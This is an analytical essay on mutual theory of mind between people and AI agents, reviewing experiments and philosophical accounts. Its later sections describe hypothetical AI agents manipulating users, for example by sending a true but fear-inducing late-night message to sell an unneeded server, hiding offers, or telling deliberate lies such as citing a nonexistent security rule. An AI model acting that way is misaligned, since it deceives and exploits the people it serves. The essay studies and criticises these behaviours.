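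Some simulated users also seemed to notice that the assistant knew things about them. In one condition, the assistant had five facts about the user, but the user wasn't told this. Users played by two of OpenAI's models asked how the assistant knew these things in 9.4% and 7.7% of their messages. When the assistant didn't have the facts, no user model asked this in more than 1.4% of its messages.

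The results depended heavily on which model played the user. When Claude Haiku 5.5 played a user described as anxious about close relationships, that description raised how often the user treated the assistant as having a mind by 24.0 points, compared with only 1.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Yan and colleagues therefore offer their findings as hypotheses to test with people. Their measure also records only whether one party treats the other as having a mind, so it would count the engineer writing to her agent as if it had beliefs even if she were wrong about all of them.

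### Making the models explicit

In *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024), Justin Weisz of IBM and his co-authors treat theory of mind as mutual when a person and an AI each have a second-order model as well as a model of the other, and both continually update their models. If the engineer wrongly believes the agent knows about the customer's deadline, a purely first-order description would miss the problem.

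Weisz and his co-authors explore the idea through three design fictions, stories about technology that does not yet exist. The first is utopian and has no serious breakdown. In the second and third, things go wrong because one party's model of the other is faulty. The stories also explore what happens when an AI knows enough about a person's knowledge and skills to act in their place.

An AI agent's faulty model of a person is more dangerous when the agent acts on that person's behalf. Suppose a colleague asks the engineer's agent whether the release can go out without the slow tests. The agent infers from the engineer's past behaviour that she would agree, and it says yes. The colleague takes this as the engineer's decision, but the engineer doesn't know that a decision has been made. She could have corrected the agent if it had given her the same answer, but the colleague who receives the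 feedback can't tell that it is wrong. This hypothetical example can show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen.

Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, try to combine two research traditions. Researchers in human–computer interaction have mostly studied how people understand AI systems, while machine-learning researchers have tried to build systems that predict what others will do or infer their goals. The combined definition has three requirements:

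- Each party has an explicit model of the other's knowledge, skills, beliefs and goals, including second-order beliefs.
- Each party can see the other's model.
- Each party can update both models.

The updates could happen in conversation or through a separate control. In one of their examples, a user moves a slider to correct the AI's estimate of her skill in Python programming. They also distinguish the chat from the shared work, such as the engineer's code. Either can reveal a misunderstanding, so an agent that monitored only the chat might miss that the engineer had already started to undo her edit.

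The definition suits the machine better than the person. Developers can store the agent's model in a file, display it and let the engineer edit it. Her model of the agent is in her head. She could write a description of it for the agent to read, but the description may be incomplete or wrong, and the agent can't change her beliefs by editing it. It has to explain something or persuade her. Two colleagues who understood each other perfectly would also not meet the definition unless they wrote their models down, so it works better as a goal for designers than as an account of mutual understanding.

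Ashktorab and colleagues argue that people will get the full benefit only if the models are at least second-order, but the evidence they cite is mostly about first-order models. In Katy Gero and colleagues' study of a word game, for instance, people won more often when they understood the AI's abilities accurately and lost more often when they overestimated them. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether second-order models improve results.

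### Does the AI need a theory of mind?

Researchers disagree about what "theory of mind" means for an AI and what difference it makes to design, as AI-ALOE's *ToMinHAI 2024 1st Workshop on Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* argues that the question is a distraction. An AI that passes a false-belief test has reproduced patterns in human behaviour, which is little evidence of how it will affect someone working with it. The paper proposes studying how people and AI systems adapt to each other during real projects.

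This is only partly an objection to Wang and Goel, because the paper recommends their framework for studying such adaptation. Wang and Goel can also reply that their design does not depend on the AI having a mind. In the Jill Watson paper, Wang and colleagues wrote of giving an assistant only "an analog" of theory of mind.

A harder version of the objection is that two parties can adapt to each other without either modelling the other. The agent might learn to put skipped tests at the top of its reports because the engineer then asks fewer questions. It would not need to represent her belief that all the tests had run. The paper also cites an experiment in which giving an AI theory-of-mind abilities did not significantly improve team performance.

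Adaptation of this kind can work well when the same situation keeps coming up, but an explicit model is more useful in a new one. If the agent represents the engineer's belief that it can reach the test server, it can warn her the first time it loses access, without first having to learn from her reaction. She can also inspect and correct a written belief more easily than a habit spread across a neural network's weights. If the agent often guesses her beliefs wrongly, however, a simple rule to always report skipped tests may serve her better.

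### Can designers specify understanding in advance?

Pafla, Hancock and colleagues (2024) raise a more philosophical objection in *The Need for a Common Ground*. Many accounts of theory of mind assume that definite objects and mental states already exist, and that the difficulty is finding out about them. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, Pafla and colleagues argue that people partly create these categories through their dealings with the world and one another. Even to see something as a hammer, a person has to ignore details such as a scratch on its head and rely on what others use hammers for.

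The engineer and her agent could have this difficulty with "the payment fix", which might mean this afternoon's edit, the edit with its tests, or everything the customer asked for. She may not have decided which. If so, she has no settled intention for the agent to discover, and the two of them have to work out what the phrase will mean.

Pafla and colleagues draw four guidelines from this view:

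- Treat understanding as something a group negotiates, and not only as a property of one mind.
- Let theory of mind emerge from interaction instead of defining it beforehand.
- Start with intentions, which infants seem to grasp before they can put them into words.
- Make representations flexible, and weaken the idea that every label has one correct value.

Pafla and colleagues illustrate emergence with a game in which players could communicate only by moving around a grid. No movement was predefined as a signal, so successful players had to make their movements meaningful. Pafla and colleagues suggest that researchers could study which strategies people use and let AI agents learn them.

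They also warn against what Smith calls inscription errors, in which researchers build an assumption into a system and later mistake it for a discovery. This is a fair criticism of the Python slider, which gives the engineer a single skill level even though she might be excellent at payment code and poor at concurrent code. It also applies to the Jill Watson surveys, in which students judged Jill on three scales the researchers had chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are not necessarily the standard dimensions of how people see an assistant.

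One reply is that a designer has to start with some categories, and that revision can change the categories as well as the entries. The engineer could delete "Python skill" and write "check my concurrent code carefully". A system that allowed this would answer much of the objection, though neither Wang and Goel's description of revision nor the slider requires a system to allow it.

Another reply is that some facts can't be negotiated. The engineer and the agent can decide together what "ready for release" means, but not whether the slow tests ran. Pafla and colleagues accept this, since they want to weaken the idea of ground truth, not abolish it. Conventions that emerge between two parties may also be hard for anyone else to follow. A colleague who takes over the project would find it easier to read a fixed list of preferences than to work out what the engineer and her agent meant by "the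 usual checks".

### What the framework leaves unmeasured

To find out whether the three stages work together, researchers would have to measure each of them in the same conversations. Suppose the agent has 20 beliefs about the engineer, of which 16 are right and four are wrong. From its behaviour she notices half of the wrong ones and objects, and the agent revises its belief properly 80% of the time. She also misreads the agent once and talks it out of a belief that was right. On average it will end up with this many correct beliefs:

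16 + (4 × 0.5 × 0.8) − 1 = 16.6

The whole process has barely helped. If she noticed all four mistakes, the total would be 16 + (4 × 0.8) − 1 = 18.2. Designers would therefore gain a lot by making the agent's beliefs easier to recognise, even if the agent formed them no more accurately. But the numbers are invented, and the studies behind the framework did not measure the real ones. The Jill Watson researchers estimated what students thought of Jill, but did not check what students believed Jill thought of them.

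The calculation also leaves out the engineer's effort. If she has to review 20 beliefs to correct three, she may reasonably decide to give clearer instructions instead. Some beliefs will also matter far more than others, so the number of correct beliefs could rise while the agent remained wrong about the only one that affects the release.

The three stages also do not depend on the AI's purpose. An agent could form an accurate view of the engineer, show it to her and revise it whenever she objected, and still use it to sell her more computing time than she needs.

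## Experiments on mutual understanding between people and AI

The most direct test of whether mutual modelling helps is to have people work with the same agent both when it models them and when it does not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a version of *Overcooked*, the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues had used. People felt better understood when the agent modelled them, but their teams did not score higher.

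### A cook that models its partner

A person and an agent shared a ring-shaped kitchen and filled orders for three kinds of burger, worth 15, 20 or 25 points. They lost 10 points for each missed order or wrong dish. The burgers shared ingredients, so when one cook picked up lettuce, the other could not tell which burger it was for.

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Every so often, its theory-of-mind component read the record of the game and wrote a short note about the person's habits and how the agent should adjust to them. One note described a player who seemed to fill the most urgent orders first and to start with the bread. The comparison agent had this component switched off.

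Zhang and colleagues also varied who could send messages. People chose from 11 ready-made messages, and the agent wrote its own in under ten words. Of 80 recruits, 68 provided usable data. Each played three games with each agent, without knowing which one was modelling them. The table gives the average of their best scores.

| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
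|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The component did not significantly change the scores, and its average effect across all 68 people was close to zero. But agreement with "I feel the agent understands me" was about a third of a standard deviation higher after people played with the modelling agent, and agreement with "I understand the agent" rose by about half as much.

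The design gave the component little chance to raise scores. Both cooks could see the whole kitchen and everything the other did, so neither could have a false belief about where the beef was. Only the other's plans were hidden. The comparison agent read the same record of the game and was instructed to consider how to coordinate better with the person. Using only each person's best game also left out the bad games, where a misunderstanding would do the most damage.

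It is also unclear how well the component worked. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired each agent with a simple program for ten games. The modelling agent averaged 136 points and the other 115.5, which they called a significant improvement. But scores varied so much from game to game that two equally good agents would differ by this much about one time in eight.

Messages seem to have hurt team performance. Teams scored highest when neither side could send messages and lowest when both could, although most people who could send them averaged fewer than one per game. People had to take a hand off the controls to send a message, and most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Some also noticed that the agent's messages did not match its actions. Each messaging condition had only 16 to 18 people, so the exact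 order of the four is uncertain, but there is little sign that messages helped.

### Four ways to improve theory of mind

A kitchen where everything is visible may be a poor place to look for benefits. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried a wider range of tasks and four ways of improving a model's theory of mind:

- A "foresee and reflect" prompt tells the model to work out what the user is trying to achieve and what they will ask next.
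- A perspective-taking prompt tells it to consider what the user already knows and may have misunderstood.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers to false-belief stories, rewritten so that "I" is one of the characters.
- Reinforcement learning rewards it for solving similar puzzles.

They applied all four to Llama 3.1 8B and the first three to GPT-4o. For tasks with a definite goal, they used tests of coding and document editing, and *ChatBench*, which turns exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into conversations. They also used tests that scored qualities such as empathy, safety and ethics in the models' replies to people seeking emotional support.

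Finally, 100 people each chose a personal problem, such as a job crisis, and discussed it with the models for three rounds. In each round they ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. Ranks range from 1 (best) to 4 for GPT-4o and from 1 to 5 for Llama. The support and ethics scores are from one of the two emotional-support tests.

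| Version | Exam questions right | Emotional support | Ethics | Average rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 83.2% | 7.36 | 6.11 | 2.53 |
| Foresee and reflect | 83.4% | 7.54 | 6.32 | 2.48 |
| Perspective-taking | 82.6% | 7.42 | 6.20 | 2.43 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 7.47 | 6.25 | 2.56 |
| Llama, unchanged | 71.4% | 7.45 | 5.92 | 3.09 |
| Foresee and reflect | 71.0% | 7.50 | 6.06 | 2.97 |
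| Perspective-taking | 69.9% | 7.53 | 6.08 | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 7.39 | 5.77 | 2.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 7.39 | 5.52 | 3.08 |

No method significantly improved results on the exam questions, coding or editing. On the emotional support test, all three modified versions of GPT-4o scored significantly higher than the original. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made Llama significantly worse on safety and ethics. Reinforcement learning caused the largest fall in ethics, although it had raised Llama's score on one set of false-belief stories from 60.5% to 80.6%.

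The people in the ranking study showed no shared preference. Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for people to notice. They also mention that people may have had strong but different favourites, which would bring W close to 0 as well. Any benefit that builds up over a conversation would not show up in this procedure, because each round could continue from a different version's reply.

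The null results for goal-oriented tasks are limited evidence that the methods don't help. The coding test had only 100 problems, so if about half the programs work, the comparison will usually miss an improvement of less than about 15 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the methods had raised scores on one of the static theory-of-mind tests by only two or three points, so there was little improvement to carry over.

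No real person took part in the goal-oriented tests either. Gong and colleagues used simulated users, arguing that established simulations are reliable enough for such tasks. The original *ChatBench* research gives some reason to doubt this. It collected 7,336 conversations with real users and found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be when they used it. A simulated user became much better at estimating real users' accuracy after training on some of those conversations.

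### The person's perspective-taking

If a model's own accuracy does not predict how well people do with it, their performance must also depend on what they contribute. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied this contribution using data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Llama 3.1 8B raised people's performance by 23 percentage points and GPT-4o by 29. Less able people gained the most, though the most able still did best overall.

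These gains do not show that people and AI worked well together, since people could have got much of the benefit by copying the AI's answers. Riedl and Rosas similarly note in a later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), that comparing people alone with people using AI cannot show whether the AI adds to what a person does or replaces it.

Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, the method Kelly and colleagues had used to study beliefs about AI, to estimate how well each person solved problems alone and with AI. They found that these were separate abilities. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but no better alone. General intelligence is unlikely to explain this, because it should have helped them in both cases.

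Perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment in the same person, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it. This makes stable differences between people, such as education, a less likely explanation, but temporary factors could still explain the link. For example, someone who finds a question interesting may think harder about what the AI needs to know and also write a better prompt for other reasons. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some people to training in perspective-taking and compare how well they then do with AI against those who weren't trained.

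Perspective-taking may work by supplying missing information, which would explain the contrast with the kitchen game. Zhang's agent had access to everything an onlooker could see in the game, whereas a chatbot has only what the user types about a problem. If the engineer realises that her coding agent has not been told about a new deadline, she can mention it, so her model of the agent improves its work even if it has no model of her.

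### Two sides that adapt

So far, each experiment has varied only one side's modelling. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) tried to let both sides adapt to each other. In their main task, an AI had to reach a goal within 80 steps on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles. It could see only the 3-by-3 area around it, while its partner could see the whole map and send short signals such as "N" or "3".

During training, both sides could change how they acted and what their signals meant. To stop either from changing too much, Li and Song added a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour:

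penalty = λ × max(0, drift − allowance)

Here drift measures how much a party's behaviour has changed, the allowance is how much it may change freely, and λ sets how heavily any excess counts. Pairs trained this way reached the goal 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for pairs in which only the AI adapted.

The partner was a neural network standing in for a person, so the result shows that two programs can learn to work together. Li and Song gave the network some human failings, such as garbling 5% of its signals, but it still learned by adjusting its weights to earn a reward. Researchers can't set a drift allowance for a human engineer as they can for a network. Li and Song acknowledge that they used no human participants and tested only short interactions.

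Even for programs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of mutual adaptation. The pairs that scored 70.3% also lacked the component that learned new signals, the component that translated between the two sides' internal representations, and an instructor program that gave guidance. Any of these could account for some of the difference. Li and Song also tested variants of the full system with different settings, and the best of these reached the goal only 15.6% of the time. In their discussion, they do not explain why such variants did so much worse than the simpler system they were meant to improve on.

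Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl that did isolate the effect of thinking about others, though again without people. Groups of ten language-model agents each proposed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. The only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. Telling the agents to think about what the others might do made the groups more stable and their guesses more complementary. Pursuing the same goal and taking different roles predicted success only in combination. This fits the research on human teams, where members need some shared knowledge and some division of labour.

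### Similar judgments and apparent minds

In *TUX*, Li, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to measure tacit understanding, the sense that someone sees things as you do without either of you having to explain. They adapted the party game *Wavelength*, in which players place an idea on a scale between two opposites. The players were 241 people and 200 AI agents that each had a simulated life story and personality. They used a slider to place, for example, "bungee jumping" between "stressful" and "thrilling".

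The Tacit Understanding Index is the average similarity between a person's and an agent's placements, usually over six items:

similarity = 1 − |person's placement − agent's placement|

Each placement is a number from 0 to 1. People scored 0.667 on average with the agent whose personality was closest to theirs, and 0.651 with agents in general. On the 200-point slider, the best-matched agent was about 67 points away from the person, and an average agent was about 70 points away.

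The difference is statistically reliable but tiny. Two people choosing random points on the 0-to-1 slider would also average 0.667, because their points would be one third apart on average. Real placements are not random, and people who favour the ends of the scale are harder for agents to match. That may be why confident people, who tended to give more extreme answers, had lower scores. The index therefore partly measures how moderate someone's answers are.

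Even a high score would be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues asked people to guess where a like-minded person would put the pointer, but asked the agents for their own view. The people and agents never communicated or worked together. The index measures how similar their judgments were, and in the earlier examples of shared mistakes, similarity was a poor substitute for accuracy. An agent could also understand that the engineer dreads bungee jumping but still put the pointer near "thrilling" when giving its own view.

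People's own needs may also lead them to see understanding in an assistant. In the simulated conversations that Yan and colleagues studied, nine of 13 user characteristics increased how often the user treated the assistant as having a mind. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised this rate by 13.4 percentage points on average, and describing them as extraverted raised it by 12.1. Adding a neutral paragraph of the same length made almost no difference, so the content of the descriptions mattered.

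When Yan and colleagues told the assistant to go along with the user and put the user's comfort first, it presented itself as having a mind 15.2 points more often and commented on the user's thoughts or feelings 11.1 points more often, but users treated it as having a mind only 1.0 point more often. If real people responded in the same way, two engineers could disagree about whether an agent understands them because of differences between the engineers themselves.

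There is good reason to doubt that they would. A language model told to play an anxious person may simply act out the description, and Yan and colleagues cite a study in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users. Differences between people also cannot explain the kitchen result, because the same people rated both agents.

### Why feeling understood and doing better come apart

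Most participants in the kitchen game thought the agent understood them better when it complemented their actions instead of repeating their work. Stepping aside or fetching missing lettuce gave them another reason to feel understood, but the score changed only if the team delivered another burger or avoided losing points. An agent with a fixed routine that happened to fit someone's style could also make that person feel understood without modelling them.

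A good user model improves results more when more requests require the agent to infer something it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the engineer makes 100 requests, and in ten of them the agent will do the wrong thing unless it works out a belief or preference she has not stated. With a user model, it gets six of those ten right, but it second-guesses two of the other 90 requests and gets them wrong. The net gain is four requests, which a small experiment would miss. If 50 requests depended on something unstated, the same error rates would give a net gain of about 29.

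This may be why *ToM-SWE*, which used deliberately vague requests, found such a large benefit when other experiments did not. Exam questions, by contrast, usually contain everything needed to answer them. Gong and colleagues suggest a related explanation: emotional support depends mainly on recognising feelings and wants, while a joint task requires the model to follow what the user knows and how their plans are progressing.

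Reading an agent's messages can take more time than its user model saves. If each of the four extra successes saves the engineer ten minutes, the user model saves her 40. But if the agent also sends a message with each of the 100 requests to confirm what it thinks she wants, and each takes her 30 seconds to read, she spends 50 minutes reading them, though she may still appreciate being asked.

In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2023) studied 29 five-person human teams that solved a problem by text chat. These people, too, found it hard to make full use of what their teammates told them, especially when there was a lot of communication. Still, a measure of theory of mind based on the first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8% of the variation in its final performance. Messages seem to be worth the effort when teammates hold different information and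 have time to read it, neither of which was true in the kitchen.

The language models in these experiments are also out of date, except for those that Yan and colleagues used. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were available in 2024, and the agents in *TUX* ran on open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In Rocca and colleagues' word game, Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better than most other models at acting on what its partner knew. A current model might therefore be able to use a note about the engineer to do better work, which GPT-4o mini could not. It might also work out what the note contains from the conversation, without a separate component. If so, switching the component on would still make little difference.

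Neither scores nor questionnaires measure whether the agent's beliefs about the person were true. Zhang and colleagues could have asked players whether they filled the most urgent orders first, and compared the answers with the agent's notes. Another experiment could give some people an agent that used notes about a different player. If they felt just as well understood, the feeling would not depend on an accurate model of them. If they felt less understood but scored the same, the agent's model would normally be accurate enough for people to notice, but they would not need that accuracy to do the task well.

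## When modelling a person becomes manipulation

The fourth premise of the case for mutual modelling is that AI systems and the companies that run them will use their models of a person for that person's good. The main reason to doubt this is that much of what an agent needs to know to help the engineer would also let it steer her.

### The argument from dual use

The argument has four steps:

1. To help someone, an AI system has to predict what she believes and wants, and how she will respond to what it tells her.
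2. The same predictions show which words would change her choice.
3. The accuracy of the model therefore doesn't settle whether the system will help her or exploit her.
4. The system's objective settles that, together with the checks on how it pursues the objective.

Suppose the coding agent can run the engineer's slow tests on a standard server, which will finish in time, or on a faster one that costs $200 more and that she doesn't need. It uses her profile to predict how likely she is to buy the faster one after each of three true messages.

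| Message | Chance that she buys |
|---|---|
| "The standard server will finish in time" | 5% |
| A list of both prices and finishing times | 20% |
| "Slow tests have delayed other releases", sent at 11 p.m. when she is tired | 60% |

An agent that tries to save her money will send the first message, and she will spend $10 on average. An agent that tries to increase the company's sales will send the third, and she will spend $120. If an agent had no information about her and picked a message at random, she would spend about $57. Compared with that, the accurate model saves her $47 when the agent tries to save her money and costs her $63 when it tries to increase sales.

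The third message works without a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane tells him about real plane crashes.

The first step is too strong if it covers every kind of help, because a fixed rule to report skipped tests helps the engineer without requiring any predictions about her. The second step also applies to some facts more than others. Her preference for small edits is useful for little except writing small edits, whereas an agent could use her tiredness to sell her something. Designers can therefore reduce the danger by keeping some facts out of the profile. They can't remove it, because theory of mind is largely about false beliefs, and an agent that knows she has one can correct it or exploit it.

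Poker illustrates the third step. Two strong players may know each other's habits, guess what the other suspects and revise their guesses with every hand. They have an excellent mutual theory of mind, and each uses it to try to win the other's money. They have also agreed to play against each other, which the engineer has not done with her agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) suggests that trickery in games may not be wrong at all.

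Research on people suggests the same. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) cites studies in which children who led bullying had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents scored higher with each extra layer of "I think that you think", up to the fifth. Children also become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, and most researchers think the ability generally supports cooperation. Understanding others well is evidently compatible with both bullying and cooperation, and the third step relies only on that compatibility.

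A company that exploits its customers will lose them to competitors only if they notice, which limits competition as a defence of the fourth premise. The engineer will probably never learn that the standard server would have been enough. Even the company may not know what its system is doing. Carroll and colleagues cite a legal argument that personalisation can produce too many different experiences for a company to monitor.

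### What counts as manipulation

Most people would call the 11 p.m. message manipulative, but philosophers disagree about why. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision. Persuasion openly offers arguments or incentives, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option. In both, the person knows about the influence when she decides. A manipulated person doesn't, so she is no longer fully the author of her choice. Manipulators usually find and target a person's weaknesses, but the paper treats this as a means of manipulation, not as part of its definition.

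On one account, manipulation is hidden influence, regardless of whether it leads to a better decision. The example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they are tempting him openly, and he can take that into account. If other friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, they are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he should drink less.

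The purpose can be hidden even when the influence is obvious. The frightening pictures on cigarette packets are plainly meant to discourage smoking. But Susser and colleagues think smokers would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to get them to drink instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as requiring covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

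Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because the target usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can't resist such pressure has been coerced, and someone who can resist but gives in has acted on a bad reason. This reply keeps the definition but only renames the problem, since an engineer whose AI agent nagged her every hour until she bought the faster server would still have reason to complain.

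Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. In one version, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly all everyday manipulation, which gives people something to think about. If "bypasses reason" covers any influence that isn't rational, the definition includes dressing up for a job interview.

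In a more promising version, manipulation corrupts reasoning. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. On his account, a manipulator tries to move them away from these ideals. The 11 p.m. message qualifies as manipulation because it makes the engineer more worried than the facts justify. Nagging doesn't have to create a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, so in 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover pressure that gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argued in the same year that no strict definition will work, and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features of manipulation they have.

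These accounts assume a manipulator with intentions. Carroll and colleagues wanted to cover AI systems that learn to manipulate without anyone planning it, so they proposed four dimensions:

- A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for this by drawing a diagram of causes and checking whether a path runs from the system's message through the person's choice to the reward. A system may still never learn to act on the incentive.
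- It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. This doesn't require consciousness. One sign would be that the agent changes tactics to keep its influence when the old tactics stop working.
- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.
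- Harm means that the person ends up worse off than she would have been without the influence. To judge this, researchers have to estimate what she would otherwise have done and decide which changes are bad.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, so their view has the same problem with nagging. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies incentive, intent and covertness to European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

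### Three hard cases

A doctor is talking to a frightened patient about an operation that nine in ten people survive. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear "90% survival" than "10% fatality", and the doctor, who thinks the operation is best, uses the first phrase. If the doctor is counting on the patient not to notice the effect, this is hidden influence. But it may not corrupt the patient's reasoning, because if her fear is out of proportion to the risk, the gentler phrase could make it more proportionate.

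Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse choosing it to get one's way. The doctor might say that one of the figures has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into someone, and takes the opportunity to push a rival for a job out of the door. The doctor could give both figures and openly recommend the operation, which would remove most of the difficulty.

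A tutor that withholds an answer so that a student will work it out is easier to defend. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system for choosing mathematics exercises has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't. Students know that tutors do this and can agree to it. But if a company rewarded the tutor for time spent in the app, it might withhold answers to keep students there. Its behaviour on any one evening might look the same as that of a tutor trying to help students learn. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out what the tutor does when a student could learn just as much in less time.

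The hardest case is a shopping assistant that has detected that its user buys on impulse and regrets it, and so hides certain offers from him. Like the friends with the articles about alcohol, it helps him, but its influence is hidden. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender system that hides options to serve its own objectives has a kind of coercive power. But someone being coerced normally knows which options are gone, and this user doesn't, so manipulation seems the better word.

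If he asked the assistant on Sunday to hide the offers, he consented to the practice, even though he can't see each time it happens, and the assistant is supporting a decision he made. If he never asked, the assistant has decided for him which of his wants to take seriously. It could also use the same model of him to choose when to show him an offer that pays the company a commission.

The philosopher Alan Strudler's description of manipulation suggests a useful test: whether the influence works only because the person doesn't know how it works. The tutor passes, because a student who knows why it is withholding the answer can still learn from the exercise. The 11 p.m. message probably fails. The doctor and the assistant could pass by explaining what they are doing, though this might make them less effective. The test misses nagging, which doesn't require a detailed user profile, but it catches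 most of the manipulation that an accurate user model makes possible.

### Lies for the good of the team

An agent can also use its model of the user's model to deceive her. Model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the user's beliefs, normally allows only corrections that the agent takes to be true. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) examines what happens without that restriction, when the agent can choose a false correction because it is shorter than a true one.

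In one example, a searcher in a damaged building takes a long route because rubble blocks several passages, and a teammate asks why. The honest answer has to mention every blockage. A false claim that one particular door is blocked would make the route look sensible at once. The searcher could give the false answer even if neither of them had bad motives or different goals.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about this lie and two other tactics. In one, a searcher falsely reports that an area is clear to make a teammate search elsewhere. In the other, the searcher blocks the teammate's path to make the teammate unlock a door the searcher needs. One group imagined doing these things to a human teammate, another judged a robot that did them to a human, and a third imagined doing them to a robot.

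Participants split into two camps, with few in between. They judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did the same. They were more willing to mislead a robot, and about 60% approved of telling it the white lie. Approval of lying to a human teammate about the route fell when participants heard that the teammate would probably find out. Participants were much happier with a true but simplified explanation that the searcher had not used in planning, and only 15% of the first group objected to it.

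The survey provides little evidence about whether people would accept such lies from a machine. Only 50 participants judged a robot that misled a human, and nobody took the role of the person misled. The questions also stated that the deception would achieve its purpose, which a real agent could not know.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati drew on medicine to ask when such lies might be acceptable. Doctors once routinely concealed things from patients, but support for this has declined. Ethical guidance on placebos limits them to rare cases in which the condition often responds to a placebo, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. Even then, the practice undermines the trust it depends on once patients know about it. It is also unclear what patients have consented to if they don't know the truth.

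They did not settle the question, but they doubted that the medical case carries over to machines. People expect a doctor to restore the patient's independence, and there is generally no such understanding between a person and a machine. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) mentions a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get him to eat healthily. He may be glad of the result and still object that he never gave the assistant that role.

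Lies also damage the mental models that mutual modelling is supposed to improve. Suppose the agent wants to restore yesterday's version of a library and tells the engineer that the security team requires it. She accepts the plan immediately, but she believes in a rule that doesn't exist and may refuse a necessary update next month. If the agent had told her only that the new version broke the build, it would have left out a lot, but it wouldn't have misled her later.

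### What the system is trying to achieve

Street sets out what theory of mind in language models could offer people, and what could go wrong, in six areas.

| Area | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working out goals | The system infers what "help me file my tax return" means to this user | It sends a resignation email for someone who was only complaining about their boss |
| Adapting conversation | It matches its tone and explanations to what the user knows | It discriminates, deceives, or says what pleases the user now at the expense of longer-term goals |
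| Empathy and seeming human | It responds with more understanding in care or teaching | Users disclose too much, become dependent or expect it to behave like a person |
| Groups with conflicting values | It weighs effects on different people and mediates between them | It gains too much influence over their relationships |
| Cooperation and competition | It works well with others or negotiates well for its user | It beats people who have no such assistant, or helps scammers |
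| Moral judgement | It takes people's intentions into account | It copies the human tendency to assume that bad outcomes were intended |

More accurate models of people would reduce the first risk, but Street argues that they would increase the risk of systems manipulating, deceiving or out-negotiating people. Many of the entries in Street's list are predictions from research on humans, but one already had some evidence behind it by 2024. Street cited findings that language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less knowledgeable. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) also lists invasion of privacy as a risk.

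Which column of the table applies may depend on the system's objective, but developers can't write the objective they want directly into a language model. They train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained on people's approval has an incentive to win approval by any available means. Such a system could learn to model a person's judgement to win her approval, whether or not that serves her interests.

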